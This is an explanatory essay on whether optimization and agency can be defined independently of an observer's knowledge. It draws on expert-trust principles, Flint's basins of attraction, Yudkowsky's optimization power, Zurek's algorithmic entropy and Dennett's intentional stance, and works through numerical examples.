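A fair coin is hidden, and Alice wants to match it by playing 0 or 1. Y peeks at the coin and plays the matching number, but fails one time in four. Z does the same but fails one time in a hundred. The failures are independent. X plays 1 if Z has failed and 0 otherwise.

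Alice ranks Y above X. X's action depends only on whether Z failed, which is independent of how the coin landed and what Y saw. Whatever X does, Y is right with probability 3/4, so Alice copies Y.

She ranks Z above Y. If they agree, she does what both of them do. If they disagree, exactly one has failed, and the odds that it was Y are

(1/4 × 99/100) : (3/4 × 1/100) = 33 : 1

so she copies Z.

But she doesn't rank Z above X. One time in a hundred, X plays 1, and she learns from this that Z has failed and that she should play the opposite of Z's number. She would still play Z's number after seeing Y's, and Y's number after seeing X's, but she would not always play Z's number after seeing X's.

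The commenter extends the example to beliefs. Y and Z now both fail a quarter of the time, and Y reports 75% or 25%. A further expert, A, sees both of their guesses and reports 50% if they disagree. If they agree on "yes", A should report

(3/4 × 3/4) / (3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4) = 9/10

and if they agree on "no", 1/10. (The comment has 15/16 and 1/16, but the example works with the corrected figures.) Alice ranks A above Y and Y above X. Yet if A reports 9/10 and X reveals that Z failed, Y must have failed too, and the answer is certainly "no".

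Demski accepted the counterexample and wondered whether some other measure of relative endorsement would be transitive. The commenter suspected that such cases arise whenever experts can pass on information about each other, but thought that requiring experts to be independent would be too strong, because it would exclude ordinary arrangements such as a warning light that shows when an instrument has broken.

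Alice can avoid the problem with a simpler ranking, based on how often she would match the coin if she copied one expert and ignored the others. The rates are 99% for Z, 75% for Y and 50% for X, and a ranking by numbers is always transitive. This ranking puts X last, although X and Z together would let her match the coin every time. It shows her which single expert to rely on, but doesn't measure how much each would add to what she has already heard.

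### Total trust

Another commenter thought Demski should have used total trust instead of belief endorsement. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) introduced total trust as a theory of when to defer to experts. Belief endorsement closely resembles Reflection, an older philosophical principle that you should adopt an expert's probabilities when you learn them. Reflection fails for experts who are unsure whether their own opinions are the expert ones.

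One of their examples has two possible worlds, a and b, which you consider equally likely. The expert gives a probability of 0.9 to a in world a, and 0.8 to b in world b. In either world, the expert is closer to the truth than you are. But if you learn that the expert gives 0.9 to a, you can work out that you are in world a. Your probability for a then goes to 1 rather than 0.9, so endorsement fails. This happens because you have learned which opinion is the expert's, and the expert doesn't know that.

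Philosophers have tried to fix this by having you adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning which opinion is the expert's. Dorst and colleagues show that this revised principle is too weak. Suppose the expert assigns a claim a probability of 0.2 when it is true and 0.8 when it is false. You know that this expert always favours the wrong answer. Yet once you and the expert learn which opinion is the expert's, you both know whether the claim is true and you agree, so the principle allows you to defer to the expert.

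Total trust compares estimates with thresholds instead. Let X be any quantity, E₁ your estimate and E₂ the expert's. You totally trust the expert if, for every X and every threshold t,

E₁[X | "E₂[X] ≥ t"] ≥ t

If you learn that the expert's estimate is at least t, yours should be at least t too, but it doesn't have to equal the expert's. Dorst and colleagues prove, for a finite number of possible worlds, that trusting the expert in this way is equivalent to being willing to let the expert make any decision for you, given your goals. It is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure.

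*Local Trust* applies the idea to the single question of whether it will rain. A forecaster may be 100%, 75%, 25% or 0% confident of rain, and your own probability is 40%. When she says 75%, you raise your probability only to 70%, because you think she is slightly overconfident. But on learning only that she is at least 75% confident, you raise it to 75%. For both to be true, she has to say 75% five times as often as 100%, given that she is never wrong when she says 100%.

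You would still do well to let her bet for you. Suppose a ticket costs 72 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. She buys it when she is at 75% or 100%. In the first case you expect to lose 2 cents and in the second you gain 28, so the average over six purchases is

(5 × (−2) + 28) / 6 = 3 cents

If you relied on your own 40%, you would never buy the ticket, so you would never make any money. Hearing her forecast and then deciding for yourself would be better still, because you would skip the tickets that lose 2 cents.

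This test seems better than belief endorsement at recognizing a skilled but imperfect agent, because slight miscalibration doesn't disqualify someone whose judgement you would gladly use. But it compares the expert with the observer, so it doesn't fix the problem of ranking experts against each other. Children also do worse on it, since few adults would let a child make all their decisions.

Requiring total trust doesn't solve the problem of the perfect predictor either. Let X(w) be the true value of X in the actual world w. The predictor's estimate of X is X(w) whatever it hears. If we set t to the expert's own estimate, total trust requires X(w) ≥ E₂[X]. The same must hold for −X, which requires X(w) ≤ E₂[X]. The expert's estimate therefore has to be exactly right for every quantity, so a perfect predictor totally trusts only another perfect predictor. This requirement excludes the lucky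 stone, but it also excludes everyone with less than complete knowledge.

Demski's later work is mainly about trust, and the observer's ignorance limits what its theorems may assume. Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. They follow a principle that Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies to agents that build their own successors. Such an agent has to approve its successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe or do. One of their theorems gives conditions under which an agent can trust its own future choices while knowing only the rule that will produce them.

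The theorem assumes that the agent can estimate the value of its future choice as well as if it knew which choice it would make. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and regard the assumption as almost a violation of the principle.

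## Can optimization be measured without anyone's ignorance?

Optimization power and endorsement both depend on what an observer believes, or on a prior or baseline that somebody chooses in place of those beliefs. It would be simpler to look only at the system, but according to *Defining optimization*, the field still has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. One proposal is to look at where a system goes from many different starting points, and another is to look at how simple its state becomes.

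### Many starts, few endings

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed. The definition doesn't mention probabilities or beliefs, and it doesn't require separating the optimizer from the thing it optimizes. To analyse people building a house, Flint imagines sealing them in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint, and treats the whole chamber as one system. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a wall, the builders put up another. By contrast, moving one billiard ball a few inches while the balls are in motion usually changes where they all come to rest.

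His simplest example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly moves downhill on the function (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² equals 2. With Flint's step size of 0.001, each step replaces x with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

From a guess of 1, the first step gives 1.004, and later steps approach 1.41421. If someone changes x to 5 while the program is running, it continues from 5 and still reaches 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

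A perfect predictor can check whether the program fits the definition. It already knows what will happen from the actual first guess, but it can also work out what would happen from others:

| First guess | After one step | Where the program ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004 | √2 |
| 10 | 6.08 | √2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1.004 | −√2 |
| 20 | −11.84 | −√2 |
| 30 | −77.76 | Ever larger numbers |

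This program doesn't reach √2 from every first guess, although Flint says that the guess can be any number. Every guess between 0 and about 15.87 leads to √2. Guesses between 15.87 and about 22.4 change sign at least once and can end at either root, and anything larger diverges. These limits follow from the arithmetic, so Laplace's intelligence and a student with a calculator would find the same ones. Neither has to be unsure about anything or imagine the world without the program.

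A reviewer of the essay pointed out that the condition about disturbances is redundant. A disturbance only moves the system to another state, and if that state is still in the basin, the system will reach the target. The reviewer added that mathematicians who study dynamical systems already call such a target an attractor. Flint acknowledges the connection.

The billiard table suggests, though, that requiring a system to withstand disturbances does exclude some cases. Friction always brings the balls to rest, so we could pick any small group of final arrangements and call the set of all starting states that lead to them a basin. But these states are so finely mixed with others that nudging a ball will almost always take the system out of the basin, so it fails the requirement. The requirement also means that somebody has to say which disturbances count.

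Flint's definition handles Filan's two awkward cases well. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but this isn't optimization under the definition, because the target states (water inside) are the same as the starting states and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return. Flint agrees that a person earning money, together with the economy, is an optimizing system, but he thinks asking whether the liver is the part that optimizes is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

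That answer leaves out something people often want to know, such as how much of a tidy room is due to the robot. Flint partly addresses this for systems that have a separate engine. Changing a single bit in a robot's memory can stop it or reverse its goal, whereas no microscopic change to a ball will make it roll to a different part of a valley. A tree has no separate engine, because every cell contains its DNA and it can regrow from a stump.

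The reviewer's larger complaint was that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different universes towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, while bacteria and runaway global warming can satisfy Flint's definition without being agents. This proposal reintroduces ignorance, but it is the agent's ignorance rather than the observer's, so a perfect predictor can still study an agent that has to learn.

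### How small is small?

We need a way to measure both the target and the basin before we can say that the target is small in comparison. Suppose a valley floor has 1,024 equal patches, and a ball always rolls to the lowest one. The basin is 1,024 times as large as the target, a ratio we could report as 10 bits. But if people only drop the ball on the four patches nearest the bottom, weighting the patches by use gives 2 bits. Similarly, Flint's program finds √2 from every first guess between 0 and 10, but from only about 11% of those between −100 and 100.

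Flint himself relies on a measure when he asks whether the whole universe, which is heading for equilibrium as a nearly uniform gas, is an optimizing system. He answers that it isn't one, or is at most an extremely weak one, because almost all possible arrangements of matter are already close to equilibrium, so the target contains nearly the whole basin. This answer is sensible if we count every arrangement equally.

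Physics supplies a natural way of counting. The complete state of a system, or microstate, consists of the position and momentum of every particle, and any set of microstates takes up a certain volume in the space of all of them. By Liouville's theorem, this volume stays the same as a closed system evolves. Unfortunately, the theorem causes trouble for Flint's definition. Suppose that after some time t, every state in a basin B has moved into a target set T. Then

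volume(T) ≥ volume(B after time t) = volume(B)

so the target is at least as large as the basin. Measured this way, no closed system ever moves from a large set of states into a smaller one.

The ball still ends up at the bottom of the valley. As it settles, friction warms the ground, and the exact motions of the ground's molecules preserve a trace of where the ball began. The ball's possible positions shrink to one patch while the molecules' possible motions multiply, so the target is small only if we look at the ball and ignore the molecules. Flint recognizes that his examples converge along only some dimensions. He also suggests allowing an outside power source, so that a system need not be strictly closed. But we still have to choose which dimensions to look at. A perfect predictor can follow the ball without forgetting anything about the molecules, but the choice to follow the ball doesn't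 come from the laws of motion.

### A baseline made of trajectories

In their discussion under *Meaning and Agency*, Demski and Altair disagreed about what Flint had achieved. Altair thought Flint's approach avoided having to detect an optimizer and then delete it. As he described it, one measures how far each possible trajectory of the system climbs the ordering and compares the supposed optimizer with the average. Demski replied that Flint never makes this comparison and only looks for basins in the dynamics, but he agreed that Flint doesn't need an unnatural baseline with the agent removed. Altair then explained that he had been describing his own view, built partly from Flint's.

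The two approaches can give opposite answers. Suppose a garden can start in eight ways, only one of which includes a gardener. The garden climbs 3 bits on Altair's relative scale from that start and stays where it is from the other seven. With equal weights, the average climb is 3/8 of a bit, so the trajectory with the gardener beats the average by about 2.6 bits. If that start gets half the weight, the trajectory beats the average by only 1.5 bits. If all eight starts include an equally good gardener, every trajectory climbs 3 bits and none beats the average, so Altair's comparison gives 0. For Flint, this is the clearest case of optimization, because the garden reaches the beans from every start.

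Altair accepts this kind of result. He says a trajectory should not count as an optimizer if most others climb as far. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley then doesn't count as one, because it would have reached the bottom from anywhere in the valley. To give it a positive score, he would have to include trajectories in other landscapes, as he did for the probes on the foggy planet, and decide how much to weight each landscape.

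Demski is right about what Flint wrote, and we can decide whether a system is optimizing in Flint's sense without averaging over trajectories. But Altair is right that measuring how much it optimizes requires weights on the trajectories. He considers the measure over trajectories a natural baseline, and thinks optimization is "only meaningful relative to some other expectation". Using that baseline helps answer the objection from a perfect predictor, since the predictor can calculate the average without doubting which trajectory is the real one, but it doesn't resolve disagreements about the weights.

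### Ice melts whatever anyone knows

Physicists faced a similar puzzle about entropy long before anyone tried to measure optimization. In Ludwig Boltzmann's definition, the entropy of a glass of water is the logarithm of the number of microstates that share its temperature, volume and other large-scale properties. Far more microstates correspond to a mixed liquid than to an ordered crystal in a warm bath, and Quanta Magazine uses this to explain why ice melts and glass shatters. Melting a ten-gram ice cube raises its entropy by about 1.3 × 10²⁴ bits, or nearly 4 bits per molecule.

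Yudkowsky saw the family resemblance. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he suggests calling his score the "negentropy of the system relative to a preference ordering", where negentropy means entropy with the sign reversed. If there are N equally weighted outcomes and M of them are at least as good as the one achieved, then

OP = log₂ N − log₂ M

The first term is the entropy for someone who knows only that one of the N outcomes occurred. The second is the entropy for someone who also knows it was one of the best M.

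Yudkowsky returns to the switch that decides whether the world survives. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty from the switch, so the second law of thermodynamics requires a bit of entropy to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. People care about the switch but not the photon. He argues that if our preferences didn't separate a few variables from everything else, the second law would make optimization impossible. Flint's ball and its warm molecules illustrate the same point. A reader wondered whether some other mind might care only about the photon, and see a photon-maximizer that happened to hit a switch.

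In the information-theoretic version, the entropy H is the average surprisal of learning the exact microstate. Someone who knows the microstate gives it a probability of 1, so H is 0. Zurek (1989) observes in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy* that a completely known microstate has no entropy on any definition of this kind. A single microstate can only turn into another single microstate, so H is still 0 after the ice has melted. H doesn't rise even for someone who doesn't know the exact microstate, provided she calculates perfectly. If she starts with a trillion equally likely microstates and works out what each one becomes, she ends with a trillion. Zurek explains that physicists get the increase they observe by selectively discarding information.

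E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who did much to connect entropy with information theory, could accept the zero. In his view, entropy belongs to a description of a thing rather than to the thing itself. The description consists of the few quantities that somebody has chosen to measure and control. He imagined two kinds of argon that nobody can tell apart. When chemists remove a partition between equal amounts of the two, nothing seems to happen, and they record no change in entropy. Later, someone discovers a substance that dissolves one kind but not the other. By her description, the mixing raised the entropy by one bit per atom, and she could have used the mixing to do work. The chemists weren't wrong, because they couldn't have obtained any work from it with their methods.

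On this view, someone who knew the motion of every molecule in a glass of warm water would be right to assign the water zero entropy. Like Maxwell's demon, she could in principle sort the molecules and turn their heat into useful work.

In the thread under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* where Baker raised his objection, another participant found this unsatisfying. If entropy measures uncertainty, we seem to have to say that "ice cubes melt because we become more uncertain of their state". Zurek makes the same complaint about a glass smashed with a hammer. He thinks the pieces are more random than the glass was because they are more disordered, not because our ignorance about them has dramatically increased.

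The complaint would refute anyone who claimed that uncertainty causes melting, but Jaynes doesn't need to claim that. Ice melts because faster molecules knock its molecules loose. Entropy explains why this happens so reliably. Almost every microstate that fits the description "ice cube in warm water" turns into one that fits "cooler water", and far more microstates fit the second description than the first. A perfect predictor can confirm this by counting, even though it knows the exact microstate of the glass. But to count, it has to use a description that leaves out nearly everything it knows, just as it did when it scored an outcome from a starting prior and a few chosen facts.

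### Adding the length of the record

Zurek wanted a quantity that doesn't disappear when the observer learns more. He found it in Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how hard a single object is to describe. The complexity K(s) of a binary string s is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a universal computer (one that can imitate any other) print s and then stop. A million alternating zeros and ones have very low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A string can also look random and still be simple, as with the binary digits of √2, one of Zurek's examples.

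Most strings have no such shortcut. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one in 2ᵏ strings of n digits has a description that saves more than k bits. *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains why the choice of computer makes only a limited difference. A program for one computer will run on another if we add a translator, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. A more serious drawback is that no program can calculate K for every string. Finding a short program proves that K is no larger than that program's length, but there may always be a shorter one.

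Zurek's physical entropy combines what an observer doesn't know with the length of a record of what she does know. If d is her data, then

S = H(given d) + K(d)

Suppose a system has 1,000 switches, each on or off, and she checks them one at a time. The table compares switches set at random with switches that alternate between on and off. A program of about 20 bits can produce the whole record of the alternating switches. The figures are approximate, and each cell gives the uncertainty first and the record second.

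| Switches checked | Set at random | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 + 0 = 1,000 | 1,000 + 0 = 1,000 |
| 500 | 500 + 500 = 1,000 | 500 + 20 = 520 |
| 1,000 | 0 + 1,000 = 1,000 | 0 + 20 = 20 |

In the random case, each bit of ignorance she loses adds a bit to her record, so her total doesn't change. Zurek, in *Algorithmic randomness, physical entropy, measurements, and the Demon of Choice*, compares ignorance and record to kinetic and potential energy, which turn into each other while their sum stays constant. In the alternating case, learning lowers the total because she discovers a pattern. An observer who knows everything has no uncertainty left, so her S is the complexity of the microstate, which is far from 0 if the microstate is random.

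The record belongs in the sum because erasing stored information takes work. Suppose an engine consists of one molecule in a box. A demon finds out which half the molecule is in and lets it push a piston from that side, which yields a fixed amount of work. The demon's memory now holds one bit about where the molecule used to be. To repeat the cycle indefinitely, the demon must erase that bit, which takes at least as much work as the engine gained. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023) describes the general case, in which the demon can remove only as much entropy from a system as it has measured, and that entropy moves into the demon's memory. A perfect predictor inside the world would be subject to the same limits. One that only observes from outside would not, but it could still calculate K.

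So Zurek gives the predictor a sensible number for any one state. Whether that number rises when ice melts is less clear. Suppose the ice and warm water are in a sealed, insulated flask with deterministic laws. To describe the exact state after a time t, one can describe the exact state at the start, give the laws and t, and tell the computer to run the laws forward. Therefore

K(state at t) ≤ K(state at start) + K(t) + a constant for the laws

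Even if t is the age of the universe, counted in the shortest intervals physicists consider meaningful, K(t) is only a little over 200 bits. The ordinary entropy of the flask might rise by about 10²³ bits. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* likewise concludes that deterministic steps can't substantially change the total.

Zurek avoids this result by describing microstates only to a certain accuracy. If the record gives each molecule's position to ten decimal places, collisions quickly make those ten places depend on digits the record left out. The old record is then no longer enough to calculate the new one, and the complexity of the state rises as the ice melts. This increase depends on how many digits someone chose to keep, but not on anyone's ignorance, since the complexity of the first ten digits is the same whether or not a predictor knows the rest.

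### Altair's proposal

Altair answered the complaint about melting ice with the same idea. He wrote that an ice cube has lower Kolmogorov complexity than the same amount of liquid water, and that this is a fact about the world, not about our beliefs. A simpler state is also more knowable, because someone can observe a few bits of it and predict more of the rest. He suggested that a system is objectively being optimized if the complexity of its state is falling, though he was still working through the mathematics.

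A perfect predictor's certainty wouldn't affect this measure. It also turns out to be close to Yudkowsky's. Suppose a state is a string of n binary digits, all strings are equally likely at baseline, and the ordering ranks simpler strings higher. Fewer than 2 to the power K(x) + 1 strings are at least as simple as x, because each needs a program of its own that is no longer than K(x) bits. So

OP(x) > n − K(x) − 1

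Altair suggests always ordering states from complex to simple, which removes the choice of ordering. On this ordering, a state whose complexity is 900 bits less than its length has at least 899 bits of optimization power.

That is a strange ordering for many purposes. Frost forming on a window lowers the complexity of the water, and Altair may call this optimization, since he accepts erosion. Wiping a computer's memory to all zeros also lowers complexity, however valuable the contents were. A novelist who fills a blank notebook raises it, because blank pages are easier to describe than a novel. The song from the 2008 discussion ranks far below the alternating digits, because an MP3 file is already compressed and the shortest program for it will often be nearly as long as the file.

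The problem is clearest with a robot that has to set 1,000 switches to one exact combination. The combination either has no pattern, like a good password, or is simply "all off". Only one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings counts as a success, so each success scores 1,000 bits of optimization power when all settings are equally likely at baseline. The changes in complexity, in bits, are very different:

| Start → finish | Fall in complexity of the switches | Fall for the switches and robot's memory together |
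|---|---|---|
| Random → all off | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Random → password | 0 | 1,000 |
| All off → password | −1,000 | 0 |

All figures ignore small corrections. In the last row, the robot hits a target as narrow as in the other rows, but the state of the switches becomes 1,000 bits more complex, which is the opposite of optimization under Altair's proposal.

Including the robot's memory fixes the middle row. Before the robot starts, a full description has to give both the random settings and the password, about 2,000 bits in all. Afterwards the switches match the memory, so one copy of the password is enough. But this correction doesn't fix the last row, and it works in the middle row only if we ignore some of the physics. Under reversible laws, information about the original settings remains in waste heat after the robot overwrites them, and the complexity of the robot, switches and heat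 together hardly changes. Somebody has to draw the line between the switches and the heat, as Yudkowsky did with the photon. Daniel C's *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* combines this kind of thermodynamics with a picture close to Flint's, in which an agent gives its surroundings an attractor. We can then predict where the bricks for a house will end up without knowing where they are now.

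Altair's proposal does better when the goal is easy to state. If a computer has the ordering, one way to describe an outcome is to give its place in the ranking. An outcome among the best M needs about log₂ M bits for this, plus the bits that describe the ordering itself:

K(x) ≤ K(ordering) + log₂ M + a small correction

With 2ⁿ equally likely outcomes, OP(x) is n − log₂ M. Substituting this gives

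n − K(x) ≥ OP(x) − K(ordering) − a small correction

A random starting state has a complexity of about n, so the left side is roughly how far the complexity falls from such a start. A strong optimizer with a simple goal must therefore produce a state much simpler than a random one, even if nobody would notice its simplicity. Dingle and Hutter (2026), in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, similarly argue that under certain circumstances, the best and worst solutions to a problem are more likely to have low complexity.

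The password takes 1,000 bits to state, which cancels the 1,000 bits of optimization power, so complexity isn't guaranteed to fall. Repetition changes the result, as with Yudkowsky's string of 30 coin flips. If the robot sets ten panels of random switches to the same password, their complexity falls from 10,000 bits to 1,000. This fall of 9,000 bits equals the 10,000 bits of optimization power minus the 1,000 needed to state the goal. A predictor that reads the robot's memory knows the goal from the first panel, but the complexity of the switches doesn't reflect it until the second.

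## Would a perfect predictor be missing something real?

Philosophers of mind discussed a perfect predictor long before Baker raised his objection, when arguing about whether people really have beliefs and desires. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues that having them amounts to being a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by taking the intentional stance. This means working out what a thing ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly.

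He compares this with two other methods. The physical stance, which Laplace's intelligence uses, predicts a thing's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that a thing will work as its makers intended. For example, you can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. You can't do this if the clock has been filled with liquid helium, because it may no longer work as designed.

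We can invent beliefs and desires to fit almost anything. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. Using the intentional stance, we predict that it will stay put, and it does. Dennett doesn't count the lectern as a believer because we already knew what it would do, so the stance adds no predictive power. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance is often the only practical way to predict anything. But practicality depends on the predictor, so a cleverer one might be able to deny that people are believers for the same reason.

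### Nozick's Martians

Dennett credits this objection to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so intelligent that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They follow Wall Street particle by particle and know days in advance what ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average, without having to think about what any broker wants. If having beliefs depends on whether the predictor needs the intentional stance, people have beliefs relative to other people but not relative to the Martians.

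Dennett finds that conclusion intolerable and answers that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict each movement of his fingers and each vibration of his vocal cords. But the effect on the market would have been the same if he had dialled or spoken differently, or if somebody else had placed the order. Similarly, you don't understand a car engine until you realize that many different devices could serve as its spark plugs. Martians who don't see which changes would leave the market unaffected have missed "a real pattern".

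This is a good reply to Martians who calculate only what will actually happen. But a perfect predictor can also calculate that the trade would have been the same if the broker had used his other hand, and different if he had asked for 600 shares. So it needn't miss the pattern, even though it gives every actual trade an all-in score of 0.

Dennett's later *Two Black Boxes* (1992) describes a pattern that does not depend on physical resemblance. Two boxes are joined by a wire. Pressing one button on the first box makes a red light flash on the second, and pressing another makes a green one flash. Scientists run billions of trials without finding an exception. This happens because the first button sends a sentence that the first box's program treats as true, the other button sends one it treats as false, and the second box checks each sentence against its own information. The scientists could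 trace any single flash through the circuits, but to see what all the red flashes have in common, they have to interpret the messages.

### The prediction contest

Dennett also imagines a contest between a Martian and an Earthling. They watch Mrs Gardner answer her telephone, repeat that the caller is coming home within the hour with his boss, and ask him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating a vast number of details, such as a car slowing at a junction five miles away and so avoiding a collision. The Earthling knows nothing about the junction, so to the Martian his success "would look like magic".

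When Dennett gave the argument in Oxford, someone in the audience pointed out that the Martian could include the Earthling in its calculations and so wouldn't be surprised by his prediction. Dennett replied that the Martian would foresee the words but would still be baffled that a mechanism so cut off from the traffic could produce a true sentence about it.

*The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology* (McGregor and Chrisley, 2020) shows that a rock could baffle the Martian just as easily. The Earthling looks at a rugged slope, sees nothing for the rock to get stuck on, and predicts that it will cross a line painted halfway down. The Martian has to calculate every bounce and can't see how the Earthling knew. So the contest doesn't distinguish people from rocks. The Martian is baffled only because Dennett seems to limit it to reasoning forwards, from each moment to the next. If it could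 also reason backwards from where the rock must end up, the Earthling's prediction would no longer baffle it.

A Martian that also calculated counterfactuals could tell the two cases apart. A barrier across the slope would stop the rock, whereas a closed road would probably send Mr Gardner home by a different route. James had used the same test on Romeo and the iron filings.

Dennett noticed that the Martian in his story already treats one human being as an agent by entering a contest with the Earthling. He suggests fixing this flaw by having the Earthling disguise himself as a Martian, but he thinks the more important point is that beings that observe, theorize, predict and communicate must see themselves as having beliefs and desires. So the Martians have these concepts, even if they never apply them to us. This doesn't help much with optimization, because understanding what a goal is doesn't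 make a predictor any less certain of what will happen.

### Patterns as short descriptions

If the Martians can miss a pattern, there must be some way to tell real patterns from imaginary ones. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposes a test that uses six pictures, called frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Every row at first alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which makes five black squares. A computer then added random errors, very few in one frame and so many in another that nobody can see the squares.

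The simplest way to send somebody a frame is a bit map, which gives the colour of each dot in turn and takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, it is shorter to describe the squares and list those dots. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". His test uses the same idea as Kolmogorov complexity, but any description shorter than the bit map is enough, so nobody has to find the shortest one.

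Suppose it takes 40 bits to describe the squares and say how many errors there are. Listing the position of each error would then take about 10 more bits per error. A more efficient method is to number every possible set of that many errors and send only the number of the correct set.

| Wrong dots | Listing each error, in bits | Numbering the sets of errors, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 130 | 110 |
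| 225 | 2,290 | 765 |
| 450 | 4,540 | 935 |

In the middle row a quarter of the dots are wrong, as in two of Dennett's frames, and people can still see the squares. Listing the errors takes far more than the bit map's 900 bits, but numbering the possible sets of wrong dots saves 135 bits. The pattern is therefore real even for somebody who knows only how to list the errors. With half the dots wrong, neither method beats the bit map, and Dennett considers the pattern gone.

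He also rules out naming the frames A to F and sending a single letter. A fair system must have a name for every possible frame of 900 dots, so each name takes 900 bits.

A pattern's visibility depends on the observer much more than its existence does. If someone rewrote a noisy frame as a string of base-16 digits, people would probably see no pattern in it, though creatures with other senses might. According to Dennett, the pattern is there even when people can't see it.

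He then applies the test to the Game of Life, where anyone who knows the state of the grid can calculate every later state with certainty. A general-purpose computer can be built out of gliders and similar objects. By one estimate, a version that also copies itself would take about 10¹³ cells and need a screen three kilometres across. Suppose such a computer is playing chess. A perfect predictor can follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realizes that the cells are playing chess can often guess the result by thinking of a good move, though she will sometimes be wrong. The predictor's certainty doesn't make the chess description any longer, so it doesn't affect whether the pattern passes the test.

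### Not needing a description

A description can pass Dennett's test even if a better one exists. The condition that ruled out the pinball in *Measuring Optimization Power* is stricter, because it requires that no better description leave out goals. This condition also led Yudkowsky to concede that a powerful enough mind could model a human without using goals.

A chess program illustrates the difference. Suppose it has 36 legal moves in each position, of which 6 are sensible. Dennett thinks half a dozen is about typical. Recording a move takes log₂ 36 = 5.17 bits if any legal move is possible, but only log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits if we assume that the program is trying to win and plays a sensible move. Suppose also that it takes 2,000 bits to explain the goal and what makes a move sensible, and 100,000 bits to write out the program itself, which reproduces every move exactly. Given the positions,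 the full descriptions have these lengths in bits:

| Moves in the record | Plain list | Goal, plus a choice among sensible moves | The program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 517 | 2,260 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 51,700 | 27,850 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 517,000 | 260,500 | 100,000 |

The goal passes Dennett's test in the second and third rows, where it beats the plain list. Whether it meets Yudkowsky's condition depends on what "better" means. If "better" means predicting moves more precisely, the program is always better, and a mind able to run it never needs the goal. If "better" means shorter, the goal is better in the second row, even for a mind that has the program and can run it instantly.

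Yudkowsky therefore concedes more than he has to. If he judged descriptions by length, the result would depend on how much behaviour there is to describe, not on how powerful the describer is. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections between nerve cells. Even if a mechanical model needed only one bit for each, it would become shorter than the goal only after a record of nearly 40 trillion moves.

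The comparison between agents and helium balloons suggests that a description can be true even if a perfect predictor doesn't need it. A predictor that tracked every molecule could do without density, as it could do without any abstraction once it had calculated the level below, but balloons would still have density.

That is a sound reply to anyone who argues from "the Martians don't need goals" to "there are no goals". However, the predictor can add up the masses of the atoms, divide by the volume, and get the same density as everyone else, whereas its all-in score is 0 where other observers get something larger. So the balloon example supports the claim that optimization is real, but it supports an observer-independent amount of optimization only if somebody can define that amount from the physical facts, as physicists do for density.

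People usually have a practical reason to prefer the simpler description. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern, and Brown has found further regularities in what Jones treats as noise. Suppose each bet is a dollar at even odds. Jones is right 75% of the time and gains 50 cents per bet on average, while Brown is right 95% of the time and gains 90 cents. But if Brown's calculations take twice as long, Jones can make two bets for each of Brown's and earn a dollar in the time Brown earns 90 cents. A perfect predictor that calculates instantly wouldn't save time by using Jones's pattern, but the pattern is just as real by Dennett's test.

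### Is the stance still relative to the predictor?

Some writers accept much of Dennett's account and conclude that agency is relative. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr (2021) argues that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, though how well the intentional stance works for a given observer is an objective fact. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, counts a system as an agent relative to an observer if the observer's best model of it includes goals and beliefs. He expects programmers to be less likely than other people to treat a laptop as having a mind, because they know how it works. By this standard, people might not be agents relative to the Martians.

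The disagreement with Dennett is narrower than it sounds. He accepts that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but holds that its success or failure is "perfectly objective". Whether a person can lift a stone depends on the person, yet a bystander can find out who can lift it. Similarly, a Martian could work out how much the intentional stance would help an observer with a human memory and an hour to think. The critics add that "agent" may be a word like "liftable", which is incomplete until somebody specifies for whom.

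McGregor and Chrisley instead object that Dennett's account is circular. Dennett explains the intentional stance as treating something as though it had beliefs and desires, then explains having beliefs as being predictable from that stance. They try to avoid the circle by describing a scientist who knows physics but has no concept of a mind.

She studies a small blob on the floor below a rugged slope. In each trial, a ball rolls down the slope and drops out of one of two chutes within five seconds. More than 90% of the time, the blob is directly under that chute when the ball drops. She doesn't know how the blob works or what path it takes. But she knows its top speed, so she can work backwards from where it will probably end up to where it must be after three seconds.

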